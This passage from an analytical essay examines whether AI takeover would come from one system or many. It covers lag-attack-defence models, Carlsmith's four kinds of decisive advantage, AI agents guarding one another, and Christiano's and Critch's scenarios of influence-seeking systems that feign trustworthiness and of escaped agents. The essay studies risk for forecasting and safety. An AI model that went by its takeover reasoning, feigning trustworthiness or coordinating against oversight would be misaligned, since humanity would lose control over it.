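With a lag of months, the four certain cases add up to 0.92. This is a minimum, because an attack that takes longer than the lag or the defence alone may still take less time than the two together. With a lag of days, the minimum falls to 0.32, and most of the probability is in the two unsettled rows.

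Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also calculate a single probability instead of a minimum. They treat each time as normally distributed and calculate the chance that the attack takes less time than the lag and the defence combined. With average times of 60 for the lag, 6 for the attack and 3 for the defence, a unipolar outcome is almost certain. With averages of 15, 30 and 3, its probability is about 0.003.

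That second case has a much slower attack as well as a shorter lag. Varying only the lag isolates its effect. If the attack stays at an average of 6 days and the defence at 3, each with a standard deviation of one day, and the lag is known exactly, the chance of a unipolar outcome is 8 percent for a lag of one day, 50 percent for three days, 92 percent for five and 99.8 percent for a week. The chance passes 50 percent when the lag exceeds the difference between the average attack and defence times, here three days.

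So a forecaster who writes "the AI" implicitly makes a claim about how the lag compares with that difference. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect the comparison to favour the attacker. Part of their reasoning comes from computer security. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's systems, the defender is safe only if both happen to find the same one. But the advantage may pass to the defender once it has the resources to find and fix nearly all its flaws, as a frontier AI developer might.

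The same lag can also decide a fast conflict but make no difference to the outcome of a slow one. In another of their examples, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the attacker wins by one unit. If scarce resources make both the attack and the defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 units and the defence takes 126, including the lag, so the defender wins.

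### The assumptions behind the result

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list eight assumptions and relax four of them. They first drop the assumption that the systems attack and defend automatically, and let each choose the action with the highest expected value. The first system then attacks if the chance of winning justifies the risk of failure. Suppose victory is worth 100 to it, leaving the rival alone is worth 20 and a failed attack is worth 0. It should attack if its chance of winning is above 20 percent. If retaliation lowers the value of failure to minus 300, the system should attack only if that chance is above 80 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the first system will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

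Letting either system attack or defend makes little difference. The second system could strike first only if its lag plus its attack time were shorter than the first system's defence time, and preparing an attack would leave it exposed.

Uncertainty about who is ahead does make a system more likely to defend, because a system that might be second has less chance of winning and more reason to expect that someone else is about to attack.

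Adding more systems has a similar effect, because an attacker must beat every rival to be the only one left, and it has to divide its resources among the attacks. If it had a 92 percent chance against each of five rivals and the results were independent, it would have a 66 percent chance of beating all five. In practice the results wouldn't be independent, since rivals that run similar software may share a weakness. Systems with different weaknesses would be harder to defeat together.

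The argument assumes throughout that the systems cannot bargain. Wars are costly, so both sides can usually gain by making a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein respond with two standard explanations from political science for why bargaining fails: each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, and neither can trust the other to keep a deal. If the second system made concessions to the first, the first would still gain by attacking later. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that both problems are especially likely in a conflict between AI and humanity, largely because people struggle to measure what AI systems can do or interpret how they work. It isn't obvious that AI systems would have as much trouble with each other. If trade gave the first system enough reason to keep an agreement, both could survive, although they might cooperate so closely that they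 acted as one.

The model also has only one round. An attack either disables the second system or leaves a multipolar world, and later events cannot change the outcome. A longer model would have to allow for a leader that tries again and for rivals that join forces after the first attempt.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think their model suits a conflict between AI and humans, because humans have no takeoff or lag and disempowering humanity would probably look more like a conventional war than a computer break-in. A system could therefore beat every other AI in the model and still have to overcome humanity. The 0.92 is the probability that only one AI system is left, not that the system causes a catastrophe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also tentatively think that worlds with several systems are safer.

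### The lead between developers in late 2026

The lead among the public models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google changes within weeks. None of these models has gone through takeoff as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define it, so their rankings are only indirect evidence about the lag between the first two systems that do. But if the companies stay this close, that lag will probably be only weeks. Each system would also have trouble knowing whether it was first, and in the model that uncertainty is a reason to defend.

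The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. This lag gives a frontier system more time to act against them, but it would also need more time. Disabling a rival company's model might mean breaking into a few data centres, whereas copies of an open-weight model can be on thousands of machines with unconnected owners.

The obvious reply is that public rankings leave out the most important systems. The leading developers have stronger models that they haven't released, so one developer could be months ahead without the public knowing.

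AI systems are also taking over the research that produces their successors. MIRI expects their share of that work to grow, and warns that progress could speed up rapidly as AI systems get better at improving AI. A small lead could then matter much more than it does now.

How much faster research helps the leader depends on whether its lead is measured in capability or calendar time. Suppose research becomes ten times faster once AI runs it, and one company reaches that point six weeks before another. By then, the first company has made sixty weeks of progress at the old pace. The capability gap has grown, but the second company is still six weeks behind if it follows the same path. The lag in the model is in calendar time, so faster research alone doesn't lengthen it. Faster research could still help the leader by shortening the time an attack takes, though a more capable defender might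 also need less time to protect itself.

The calendar lag itself grows only if the second company progresses more slowly than the first did, perhaps because it has less computing power or because the leader keeps its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that secrecy could help a project keep its lead even if AI progress is gradual. He thinks that if AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive, since it would equal about thirty years at the old pace. His argument fails if leaks also become ten or more times faster. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later wrote that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version, so these figures are at best a rough guide.

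### How large a lead would have to be

The lead that would justify writing about a single AI system has no fixed length. It must be longer than the time the leader needs to attack minus the time its rivals need to defend themselves, and this must hold for every rival that could affect the outcome. If the leader could break into rival companies and destroy their models in ten days, and they needed four days to secure themselves, a lead of just over six days would be enough. If stopping them instead took two years of building factories or winning political power, and their defence still took four days, the leader would need a lead of almost two years.

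The visible leads among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are shorter than the six months in Bostrom's example and the roughly four months at the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. With a lead of a few weeks, "the AI" is accurate only if the first system could disable every frontier rival within about that time, and would choose to. A forecaster who believes this can still write "the AI", but should state that assumption as a separate stage with its own probability.

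## The view that only the combined power of AI systems matters

A forecaster who is unsure whether one AI system will dominate can leave that question open and ask only whether humans will lose power to AI systems, however many there are. Carlsmith defends this approach in his 2021 report. He thinks the way AI develops will affect whether a single system dominates, but that nobody could determine the size of the risk just by knowing whether one will.

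Carlsmith's comparison with chimpanzees shows that disempowerment doesn't require a single ruler, so AI systems could be rivals and still leave humans with no power. The comparison is much weaker as evidence that humans will be disempowered because, as he points out, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of how they build AI.

He also lists ways an AI system might gain power, such as hacking, acquiring computing power, making money, and paying or persuading people to help. He thinks these matter in roughly the same way whether one system uses them or many do. But a system's success also depends on the opposition it meets, some of which could come from other misaligned systems with different goals. Two systems that spend most of their strength fighting each other may threaten humans less than two that cooperate, so combined power is not simply the sum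 of each system's power.

On this view, the number of agents can still affect the probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith expects more and more developers to become able to build APS systems, which makes it more likely that at least one of them will fail, unless alignment turns out to be easy. Each deployment may add only a little risk, but these risks accumulate. The misbehaviour of systems that never coordinate could also add up to a catastrophe that no single deployment caused.

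Carlsmith also worries that developers who spend less on safety will improve their systems faster, which could leave the least cautious developers with the most powerful systems. But he notes that responsible developers may have more resources and talent, and that competition in the pharmaceutical industry hasn't produced a race to the bottom on safety. These considerations all raise or lower a probability, and none of them requires specifying the number of systems at any stage.

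### Four kinds of decisive advantage

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith distinguishes four things that the combined power of AI systems could mean: a unilateral advantage, a coordination advantage, a short-term correlation advantage and a long-term correlation advantage.

| Kind of advantage | Definition | What would turn it into a catastrophe | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
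| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other | That agent tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough relative to each agent |
| Coordination | A set of agents could take over by working together, and they are able to do so | All of them choose to take over and coordinate | Rely less on AI agents to restrain each other, and prevent them from coordinating |
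| Short-term correlation | Nearly all humans would lose power if a set of agents each sought it within a short period, even without coordinating | All of them seek power within that period | Very difficult, because preventing coordination is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | All of them seek power within the longer period | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

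Each of these advantages makes human safety depend on what AI systems choose to do, because they would succeed if they tried, though none is a catastrophe in itself. Carlsmith notes that some groups of people, such as an army that could overthrow its government, may already have something like a coordination advantage, at least within a single country. He suggests asking how much of people's comfort with such groups depends on the groups' good intentions, how much on other things, and whether those other things would also hold for AI.

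The two correlation advantages differ only in the length of the period, but that length matters a lot. Humans might well lose power if every AI agent turned against them at the same instant, but without coordination that is extremely unlikely. A longer period makes it easier for enough agents to act within it, but also gives people more time to respond. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Agent A escapes from an AI company and copies itself onto servers in one country, and Agent B later does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing about A. If B escapes a few days after A, people have to deal with both at once, whereas after six months they may already have regained control.

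Agents could also act at about the same time for reasons other than chance. A war or natural disaster could give many of them a better opportunity to seize power. One agent's attempt could prompt others to act because the attempt has weakened society, because they expect that agent's capture to hurt their own chances, or because they want a share of what the agent wins. They might join an attempt already under way without having communicated beforehand. Carlsmith acknowledges that this last case blurs the line between coordinated and uncoordinated takeovers.

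### How restraining one agent can give power to a group

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI agent can ever take over. But they may need other AI agents to do it. Defending against a superintelligent hacker might require a superintelligent security system. People might need another AI to supervise an assistant whose behaviour they can't understand. A country facing an AI-run army might need one of its own.

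In one case, Agents B, C and D guard Agent A, which would defeat humanity if they stopped opposing it. The four together therefore have enough power to defeat humanity, and they have a coordination advantage if they can coordinate.

This argument can fail in two places. First, people may not need AI agents as guards. Humans, possibly including detailed computer emulations of human brains, could do some of the work, as could AI systems that don't pursue goals of their own and ordinary technology that people can verify. Second, defence may be easier than attack in some areas, so that weaker guards are enough. Carlsmith still thinks AI agents will probably have to restrain each other eventually if development continues unabated.

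Even then, people may be able to keep the agents from coordinating. Carlsmith considers this a promising defence against systems that are only somewhat more capable than people, and thinks researchers have neglected it. He doubts it would work against highly superintelligent agents in settings that humans can't understand.

Using AI agents as guards could still greatly reduce the risk. In an invented example, Agent A has a 20 percent chance of having a unilateral advantage without guards and a 50 percent chance of using it if it does, so the risk of a takeover by A is 10 percent. With three guards added, a takeover needs all four agents, which are able to coordinate half the time. If each agent has an independent 50 percent chance of being willing, all four are willing one time in sixteen, and the risk falls to about 0.6 percent. If they are always willing or unwilling together, perhaps because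 they had the same training, the risk is 5 percent. An estimate that counts only takeovers by a single agent would be zero in both cases.

Willingness may also depend on how many agents have to cooperate. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith writes that the classic arguments for AI risk usually assume one superintelligent system that can take over very easily and in many ways. He sees their neglect of cases where AI systems need each other as an important weakness. A system that needs allies usually has to consider the consequences of failure, which a system almost certain to succeed can ignore.

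Carlsmith says an agent's decision depends on five things: how good its best peaceful option is, how much it values the result of a takeover, how strongly it objects to what a takeover would involve, how likely the takeover is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. Sharing power with agents that have different goals makes the result less valuable. In the example of a first system deciding whether to attack its rival, winning alone was worth 100, the peaceful option 20 and failure nothing, so an attempt was worthwhile above a 20 percent chance of success. If the agent had to split the same gains equally with three others, success would be worth 25, and, leaving aside any objections to the methods, it should join only if the chance of success were above 80 percent.

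A commenter on that essay went further, arguing that AI systems would often gain more from lawful trade than from war and have no strong reason to unite against humans. A future war might instead be between two alliances that each included both humans and AI systems. Another commenter replied that AI systems could also take control without violence, for example by spreading an ideology that persuaded people to submit to them. If the first commenter is right, groups of AI systems may often have a coordination advantage but seldom use it. Carlsmith is more optimistic about avoiding unilateral advantages than about avoiding situations in which AI systems with different values could take over together.

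### What "in aggregate" can hide

Stage 5 of Carlsmith's 2021 decomposition counts power gained "in aggregate", so it covers all four kinds of advantage. The wording is correct, but a probability for stage 5 doesn't show which events the forecaster thinks likely. A decision by one agent, an agreement among many, and a series of separate decisions are very different things to predict.

Here are two invented forecasters who both agree with Carlsmith's 40 percent for this stage.

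| How humans lose power | Forecaster who expects one winner | Forecaster who expects many agents |
|---|---|---|
| One agent takes over alone | 36% | 4% |
| Several agents take over together | 2% | 14% |
| Agents act separately within a short period | 1% | 12% |
| Agents act separately over a long period | 1% | 10% |
| Total for stage 5 | 40% | 40% |

Two people who seem to agree about the risk could disagree almost completely about how to reduce it. Suppose developers find a way to stop any single agent from taking over, without making the other outcomes more likely. The first forecaster's total falls to 4 percent, but the second's falls only to 36 percent. Completely preventing coordination between agents would instead lower the first's total by 2 points and the second's by 14. In practice, if the method for stopping single agents relies on AI agents as guards, it may shift some of the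 probability from the first row to the second.

Carlsmith's reasons for his 40 percent apply to one system as well as to many, so they don't show how he would divide it between the two cases. He notes that there is a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the complete disempowerment of humanity. He also thinks that a world where misaligned AI had done that much damage would already be in serious trouble.

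He concedes that people who disagree about a stage may have different things in mind. He replies that each forecaster can stick to one interpretation, and that the overall probability of permanent disempowerment is less ambiguous than the separate stages. This works well for someone forecasting alone, but less well when people compare or average their figures, because the average of the two forecasts above is 40 percent, which doesn't show that the forecasters disagree.

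### Adding up the four possibilities

One reply is that a forecaster can estimate the probability of each of the four possibilities and add the results. The wording of stage 5 would stay the same, and the separate estimates would show how much each possibility contributes to the stage's probability.

The four kinds of advantage overlap, however. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith treats a unilateral advantage as a coordination advantage held by a set with only one member. A group that could win by working together might also win if its members acted separately at about the same time. To avoid counting a catastrophe twice, the forecaster can put each one in the first category that fits:

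P(stage 5) = P(one agent's attempt is enough) + P(otherwise, agents take over together) + P(otherwise, they act separately within a short period) + P(otherwise, they act separately over a long period)

Each term can include the chance that the advantage arises and the chance that agents use it. The 14 percent in the table, for instance, could come from a 70 percent chance that some group gains a coordination advantage, multiplied by a 20 percent chance that the group uses it to cause a catastrophe outside the first category. Someone who thought such advantages were almost inevitable could still give this term a low probability if they expected agents not to use them.

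Some catastrophes will be hard to classify as the work of one agent or several, such as an uprising that other agents join halfway through or a takeover by many copies of one model. Carlsmith would generally count the copies as one agent if they shared the same goals for the world. But moving a catastrophe from one category to another doesn't change the total risk. A considerable advantage of aggregate wording is therefore that a forecaster can estimate the total without deciding exactly what counts as one agent. An estimate for a stage that covered only a unilateral advantage would depend heavily on that decision.

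The sum still covers only what stage 5 covers. A commenter on the essay argued that humans could lose meaningful control before any AI system or group had a decisive advantage. Such a loss would fall outside all four categories if it didn't involve power-seeking.

Carlsmith also describes a less complete loss in which people can't remove misaligned AI systems, or aren't willing to make the sacrifices that would take, and end up sharing power with them. Stage 5 would then be false, because humans would still have some power. He thinks the situation would probably be dire anyway, and doubts that it would be stable, since systems with long-term goals would have reasons to keep seeking power. If such an arrangement lasted until 2090 and then collapsed, it would count as a success in a forecast that ended in 2070.

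## The view that many agents lower the risk

A forecast about one misaligned AI system can leave out what other AI systems would do to stop it. If they would usually succeed, the forecast overstates the risk.

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, raised this objection to Carlsmith's report. He expected dangerous systems to appear in a world already full of capable AI, some of it built for defence. He compared these dangerous systems to China and Amazon, which he described as misaligned agents that the rest of society keeps in check. He accepted Carlsmith's estimate that misaligned systems would do a trillion dollars of damage, but halved the probability of stage 5, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, from 40 to 20 percent. That change alone lowers Carlsmith's overall risk estimate from 5.1 to about 2.6 percent.

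Carlsmith replied to Aschenbrenner that competition among AI systems protects people only if people can compete too. He imagined several powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website, that could not defeat one another but could each overpower humans. People could stay competitive by building aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones, which Carlsmith thought might be too difficult. Or they could rely on other advantages, such as better security or control of computing hardware, which he expected to be a temporary fix if it worked at all. He also doubted that people could simply order one misaligned system to fight another, since they would have to give it enough power to win. He still found some comfort in the thought that people might bargain with various misaligned systems of moderate power instead of facing a single AI bloc.

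### How many aligned systems are enough

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for many agents with a thought experiment. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one of them defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of an aligned ruler. If a large population survives instead, about a tenth of its members will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people are more likely to survive in the second case, provided the aligned systems amount to a "critical mass".

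Whether ten systems are safer than one depends on how many aligned systems it takes to protect people. If each system independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of the ten is aligned is 65 percent. The chance of at least two is 26 percent, and of at least three, 7 percent. So ten systems are safer than one if two aligned systems are enough, but more dangerous if it takes three.

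The next table extends the calculation to a hundred systems, assuming that the critical mass is a fixed share of the population.

| Share that must be aligned | Chance with one system | Chance with ten | Chance with a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 55% |
| 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 10% | 7% | Almost zero |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that adding more systems might always make humanity safer, but in this example the effect depends on what share of them must be aligned. The larger the population, the closer the aligned share is likely to be to 10 percent. That makes humanity safer if 5 percent is enough, since a hundred systems would reach that 98 percent of the time. It makes humanity less safe if 20 percent is needed, because a small population has a better chance of being unusually well aligned. All of this assumes that each system's alignment is independent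 of the others'. If one shared training method determined whether every system was aligned, the chance that they were all aligned would be 10 percent, however many there were.

Humans might also survive with very few aligned systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and think humanity could do the same among misaligned superintelligences. But a small state usually has something its partners want. Humans would have plenty to offer while they still owned the power stations and ran the courts, but less once AI systems could do without human help.

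Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a long and indecisive war between AI systems could make humanity a "civilian casualty", even if many of the systems were aligned. If such wars were likely enough, gambling on a single ruler might be safer, but they think it probably isn't. Even without bargaining, which their lag-attack-defence model rules out, an AI system might hold back from attacking because it could lose trade or face retaliation if the attack failed. They think this deterrent could grow with the number of systems, since more of them could impose sanctions.

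This does not mean that developers should build more superintelligences. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that more projects would make it harder for humanity to decide never to build power-seeking AI, and harder to find and disable dangerous systems. In an invented example with a few projects, the chance of producing power-seeking AI is 50 percent and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe is 80 percent, so the total risk is 40 percent. With many projects, the first chance rises to 80 percent and the second falls to 60 percent, but the total risk still rises to 48 percent.

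### A survival story that was missing

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the risk from four survival stories (technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight), which gives the right result only if there is no other way to survive. Leonard Dung argues in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a commentary in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, that Cappelen and colleagues partly neglect worlds with many superhuman AI systems.

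Dung describes a world in which AI systems keep getting more powerful, so neither plateau happens. Many of them, perhaps all, are misaligned, so alignment fails. Some have escaped human control completely, so nobody oversees them in any normal sense. Humanity survives only because the other systems might stop any system that tried to take over. If the systems are numerous and coordinate badly, Dung thinks people could ideally be as safe as they would be after a plateau. He suggests humanity has survived its own members for a similar reason, since no single person can destroy everyone else and large groups that might want to would struggle to coordinate.

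Dung argues that adding a story that covers every other way to survive, or defining oversight broadly enough to include a stalemate between AI systems, completes the list without correcting the estimate. Someone who gave oversight a 10 percent chance while thinking about monitoring and off switches didn't allow for a stalemate, even if the definition includes one. And no one can estimate the probability of "everything else" without some idea of what it includes.

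Dung concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk and that arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound, and he recommends using both. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong. But these are true bounds only if the probabilities of the listed stories are correct. A forecaster who is much too hopeful about alignment, for example, will set the upper bound too low.

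Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied in *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics*. They are happy to add multipolar outcomes as a fifth survival story, and they agree that, strictly speaking, their method gives an upper bound on the risk. But they doubt that it exaggerates the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter may have missed another reason the friend might stay away, but probably not a very likely one.

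The size of the exaggeration depends on the fifth story, which multiplies the risk by its chance of failing once the other four have failed. The pessimist who gave each of the four stories a 10 percent chance had a risk of 65.6 percent. Giving the fifth story 10 percent as well lowers this to 59 percent, and giving it 50 percent lowers it to 33 percent. The dispute is therefore about how likely a protective balance among AI systems would be if the other four stories had failed.

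The reply partly misses Dung's point on that question. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a world in which aligned AI systems restrain misaligned ones. They liken this to scalable oversight, a field of research on using weaker AI systems to control stronger ones, and propose estimating how likely it is from the field's track record. But Dung's stalemate could protect people even if no system were aligned, and the track record of scalable oversight is a poor guide to how likely that is.

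Cappelen and colleagues make a more relevant argument in their original paper. They expect safety and danger to advance at uneven rates, so that over thousands of years danger will sometimes be ahead. They briefly apply this to misaligned systems locked in conflict. A stalemate would have to survive every period in which attack became easier than defence.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues also give a simple model in which many superintelligences are safer than one. If the systems bargain peacefully, the aligned ones should get a share of the world's resources roughly equal to their share of the population. At the thought experiment's 10 percent figure, humanity and its allies would get about a tenth of everything. Under a single ruler, they would have a one-in-ten chance of getting it all. The expected share is the same, but people survive almost every time with many systems and only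 one time in ten with a single ruler.

They then list three ways the model could fail. The systems might fight instead of bargaining. It might be easy for misaligned systems to destroy humanity despite the aligned ones. And the extra constraints on aligned systems might make them less capable, which would weaken their bargaining position. This loss of capability is known as the alignment tax. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to say which kind of world is better for humanity, a more cautious view than the one Goldstein took with Kirk-Giannini.

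Under this model, pessimists about alignment seem to have more reason to prefer many agents. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the systems bargain peacefully and, if they do, a 50 percent chance that the misaligned ones leave humanity alone, with no survivors otherwise. Humanity then has a 25 percent chance of survival. That is much better than a 10 percent chance under a single ruler but much worse than a 60 percent chance, unless having more aligned systems also made the population a good deal safer.

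### Whether a balance could last

*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* asks whether human values could survive in a world of many competing AIs. In January 2026 Millidge argued, without much confidence, that such a world is more likely than one with a single ruler. If training a successor takes three to six months, a leader only a few months ahead has time for very few rounds of self-improvement before its rivals begin theirs. He also thinks the returns to AI research are probably diminishing.

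A small lead could still grow, because a system with more resources can use them to gain more. He expects coalitions to prevent this, as they do in multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*. A player with an early lead over computer opponents usually builds on it and wins, but human opponents anticipate this and join forces. Likewise, an AI system that could defeat any one rival might be unable to defeat several together, and the result could be a fairly stable balance between alliances. The games usually end up with two alliances that stay at war with each other.

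If AI systems did the same, the balance might last for a very long time and still be dreadful for the people under it. Even a peaceful balance might not protect them. *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, proposes using a variety of AI systems to recreate the checks and balances of the US constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) objects that the systems might respect those limits among themselves but treat humans as an unchecked government would.

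The 10 percent gamble leaves out other dangers of having a single ruler. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists several, including corruption inside the organisation that controls the AI, and accidents with no second system to limit them. Rival powers might also launch a catastrophic attack to prevent anyone from becoming the single ruler. A forecast based only on whether the winner is aligned would leave out the risk of such a war.

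Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions whether advanced AI has to consist of agents with goals of their own. He argues that studies of superintelligence have borrowed an idealised model of human decision-makers. In his alternative, people use many AI services, each doing a particular task with limited time and resources. Some of those tasks would be AI research, so the services could keep improving and together do almost anything, without anyone building one superintelligent agent.

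In Carlsmith's decomposition, Drexler's argument is mainly a reason to doubt stage 2, that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument about a balance of power is a reason to doubt stage 5. So far, however, a few companies have offered general-purpose models that each do the work of many services. Carlsmith also thought that systems able to plan and to understand power would probably outperform narrow ones at science, strategy and persuasion, which would give companies a reason to build them.

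### Selection for power-seekers

Even if most systems start out aligned, competition may favour the ones that aren't. An aligned system spends some of its resources on people. A rival that spends everything on expanding and copying itself should, other things being equal, grow faster and eventually control most of the resources. A singleton could prevent this by suppressing competitors and checking its own successors carefully before running them.

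The speed of this process matters. Suppose aligned systems begin with 90 percent of the world's AI capacity and grow by 10 percent a year, while misaligned systems grow by 12 percent. The misaligned share doubles to about 20 percent in 44 years, reaches half in about 122, and is nearly all of the capacity after a thousand. If aligned capacity instead doubles every year and misaligned capacity grows 2.2-fold, the misaligned share reaches half in about 23 years. With slow growth, selection might hardly affect a forecast that ends in 2070, like Carlsmith's, but it could undermine a survival story that has to hold for millennia.

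While aligned systems held most of the capacity, they could restrict how fast the others grew. An aligned system could also postpone helping people until its position was secure, so that it lost nothing to its rivals in the meantime. But people watching it would find it hard to distinguish from a system that seeks power.

Millidge is more hopeful in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). Humans, like all other species, are the product of intense Malthusian competition, in which populations grow until resources run short. Since that process produced human values, competition can't always destroy them. This is a good reason to think that competing AI systems could develop something like trust or loyalty, but a weaker reason to think they would extend it to humans, because they might need each other for trade and defence long after they stopped needing people.

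## The view that many agents add routes to catastrophe

People could also lose control to AI systems that never try to take it, because the systems compete, fight or make people dependent on them. Carlsmith's decomposition covers only catastrophes in which misaligned systems seek power, so on this view his total risk estimate is too low. The shortfall depends on how often these other catastrophes would happen in worlds without misaligned power-seeking, which the best-known scenarios don't establish.

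### Measurable targets and influence-seeking systems

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes two ways for people to lose control of a society that uses AI everywhere. The first arises because trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether it helped Bob work out what sort of society he wants. AI makes the measurable goals much easier to reach, so progress on them increasingly outpaces progress on goals that are hard to measure. Police forces lower the number of complaints, eventually by suppressing them. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is changing the world.

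For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. As the systems get more complex, people need AI to find the fixes too, and that AI is also pursuing something measurable. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while.

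This scenario might not meet Carlsmith's stage 4, which requires a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned power-seeking, because a system that keeps complaints low may not be seeking power. But Christiano's examples also include extortion and the manipulation of regulators, which a forecaster could reasonably count as power-seeking.

His second scenario concerns systems that seek influence, for its own sake or for some other goal. Such a system would do well in training because pleasing its trainers helps it gain influence. If developers then give more power to systems that seem trustworthy, they reward the appearance of trustworthiness. The systems behave well until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack leaves society unable to recover from many failures at once. Then a few systems go wrong, the disruption spreads, and more systems go wrong.

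Carlsmith's stages include this scenario, though a decomposition that required one system to win alone would leave it out. Christiano warns that if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. The first trillion dollars of damage might then come during the final collapse, in which case the chance of going from stage 4 to stage 5 would be far higher than Carlsmith's 40 percent.

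Christiano calls these the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment", meaning if AI systems don't try to do what their operators want. He also thinks the basic problems would be the same if fast progress caused them to arise inside a single lab. Having many systems gives influence-seekers more opportunities, but in both scenarios the danger begins with misalignment.

### The Production Web

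Critch goes further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, telling stories of human extinction in which "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause".

The main scenario, the Production Web, begins with software that helps managers run their companies. Companies that let it make more decisions do better, and the rest have to copy them. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and utilities start trading mainly with each other, until together they need nothing from anyone else. They replace their remaining workers, with generous retirement packages, and stop using banks, which are too slow, so regulators lose the paper trail. Consumers get cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that the companies harm anybody. By the time people agree that the companies are a threat, they depend on them too much to shut them down.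 The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

Critch then changes the details but not the ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and governments demand better reports, but countries with strict rules fall behind and loosen them. He calls this kind of process robust, because it carries on if someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic, because it doesn't depend on who performs which step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, they catch up again, and it makes no difference who walks in front. It can even be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away. Likewise, aligning or closing one AI company might achieve little if competitors took over its role, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive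 pressure.

Whether the Production Web satisfies stage 4 depends on what the designers intended. It does if the companies gain power because of flaws in their objectives. But if their owners asked for growth regardless of the consequences and got it, the power-seeking isn't misaligned in Carlsmith's sense, and the decomposition doesn't cover the scenario.

Another of Critch's stories, the flash war, clearly fails stage 4. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and to retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people decide to retaliate because of a false report from the AI. Neither system seeks power, and a warning system may not need to make plans, so the story might already fail at stage 2. Critch accepts that someone could call this an accident and that more reliable systems would help, but he also blames the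 practice of answering threats with threats.

### Whether these stories need misaligned AI

Christiano objected that most of Critch's stories would end well if each AI system were properly aligned with the person or company it worked for. He saw no reason for a company aligned with its shareholders to try to maximise production. It could automate, trade and grow as fast as its rivals, then spend the proceeds on whatever its shareholders wanted. If food and water ran short, it would work hard to secure them. An aligned automated chief executive would also warn the board about where things were heading.

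Critch replied that the board would already have told the chief executive to move too fast for such conversations, because rival boards had done the same. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but they fail to agree to do so. He was willing to call the companies misaligned, though he prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree. Each system is aligned well enough for its owner to keep using it, but the web as a whole is not aligned with humanity. He also warned against treating "almost perfectly aligned" as "aligned", because small shortfalls compound. A system with a 99.99 percent chance of making each decision acceptably has only a 37 percent chance of making 10,000 independent decisions acceptably.

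Christiano took this to mean that people in the story were trading some alignment for speed, so better alignment methods would let them give up less. The two also disagreed about how far a society would fall behind by looking after humans. Christiano thought it would barely fall behind, because it could give everyone a rapidly rising standard of living with a small part of its wealth and invest the rest. Critch agreed that the long-run effect was tiny, but thought that ignoring human values could bring a larger advantage early on, while many AI systems were first gaining power.

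Critch also suggested that the production-maximising parts of rival societies might cooperate better than the societies themselves do. Christiano asked why American manufacturers would share their methods with Chinese ones, when companies that gave their methods away would lose to companies that sold them. Critch answered that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less. But that deal could benefit both owners, so it doesn't explain how the owners lose out.

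Christiano has the better case about the Production Web as written. Critch says the companies' "true objectives" are opaque parameters left over from training, which is a standard description of misalignment. All seven of the well-known takeover scenarios compared earlier, including two of Critch's, involve misalignment of some kind. A forecaster who adds the Production Web to a decomposition that already covers misaligned systems would therefore count much of the same risk twice. This objection is weaker against the flash war, which needs only an unreliable system and two hostile governments.

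### Decisive and accumulative risk

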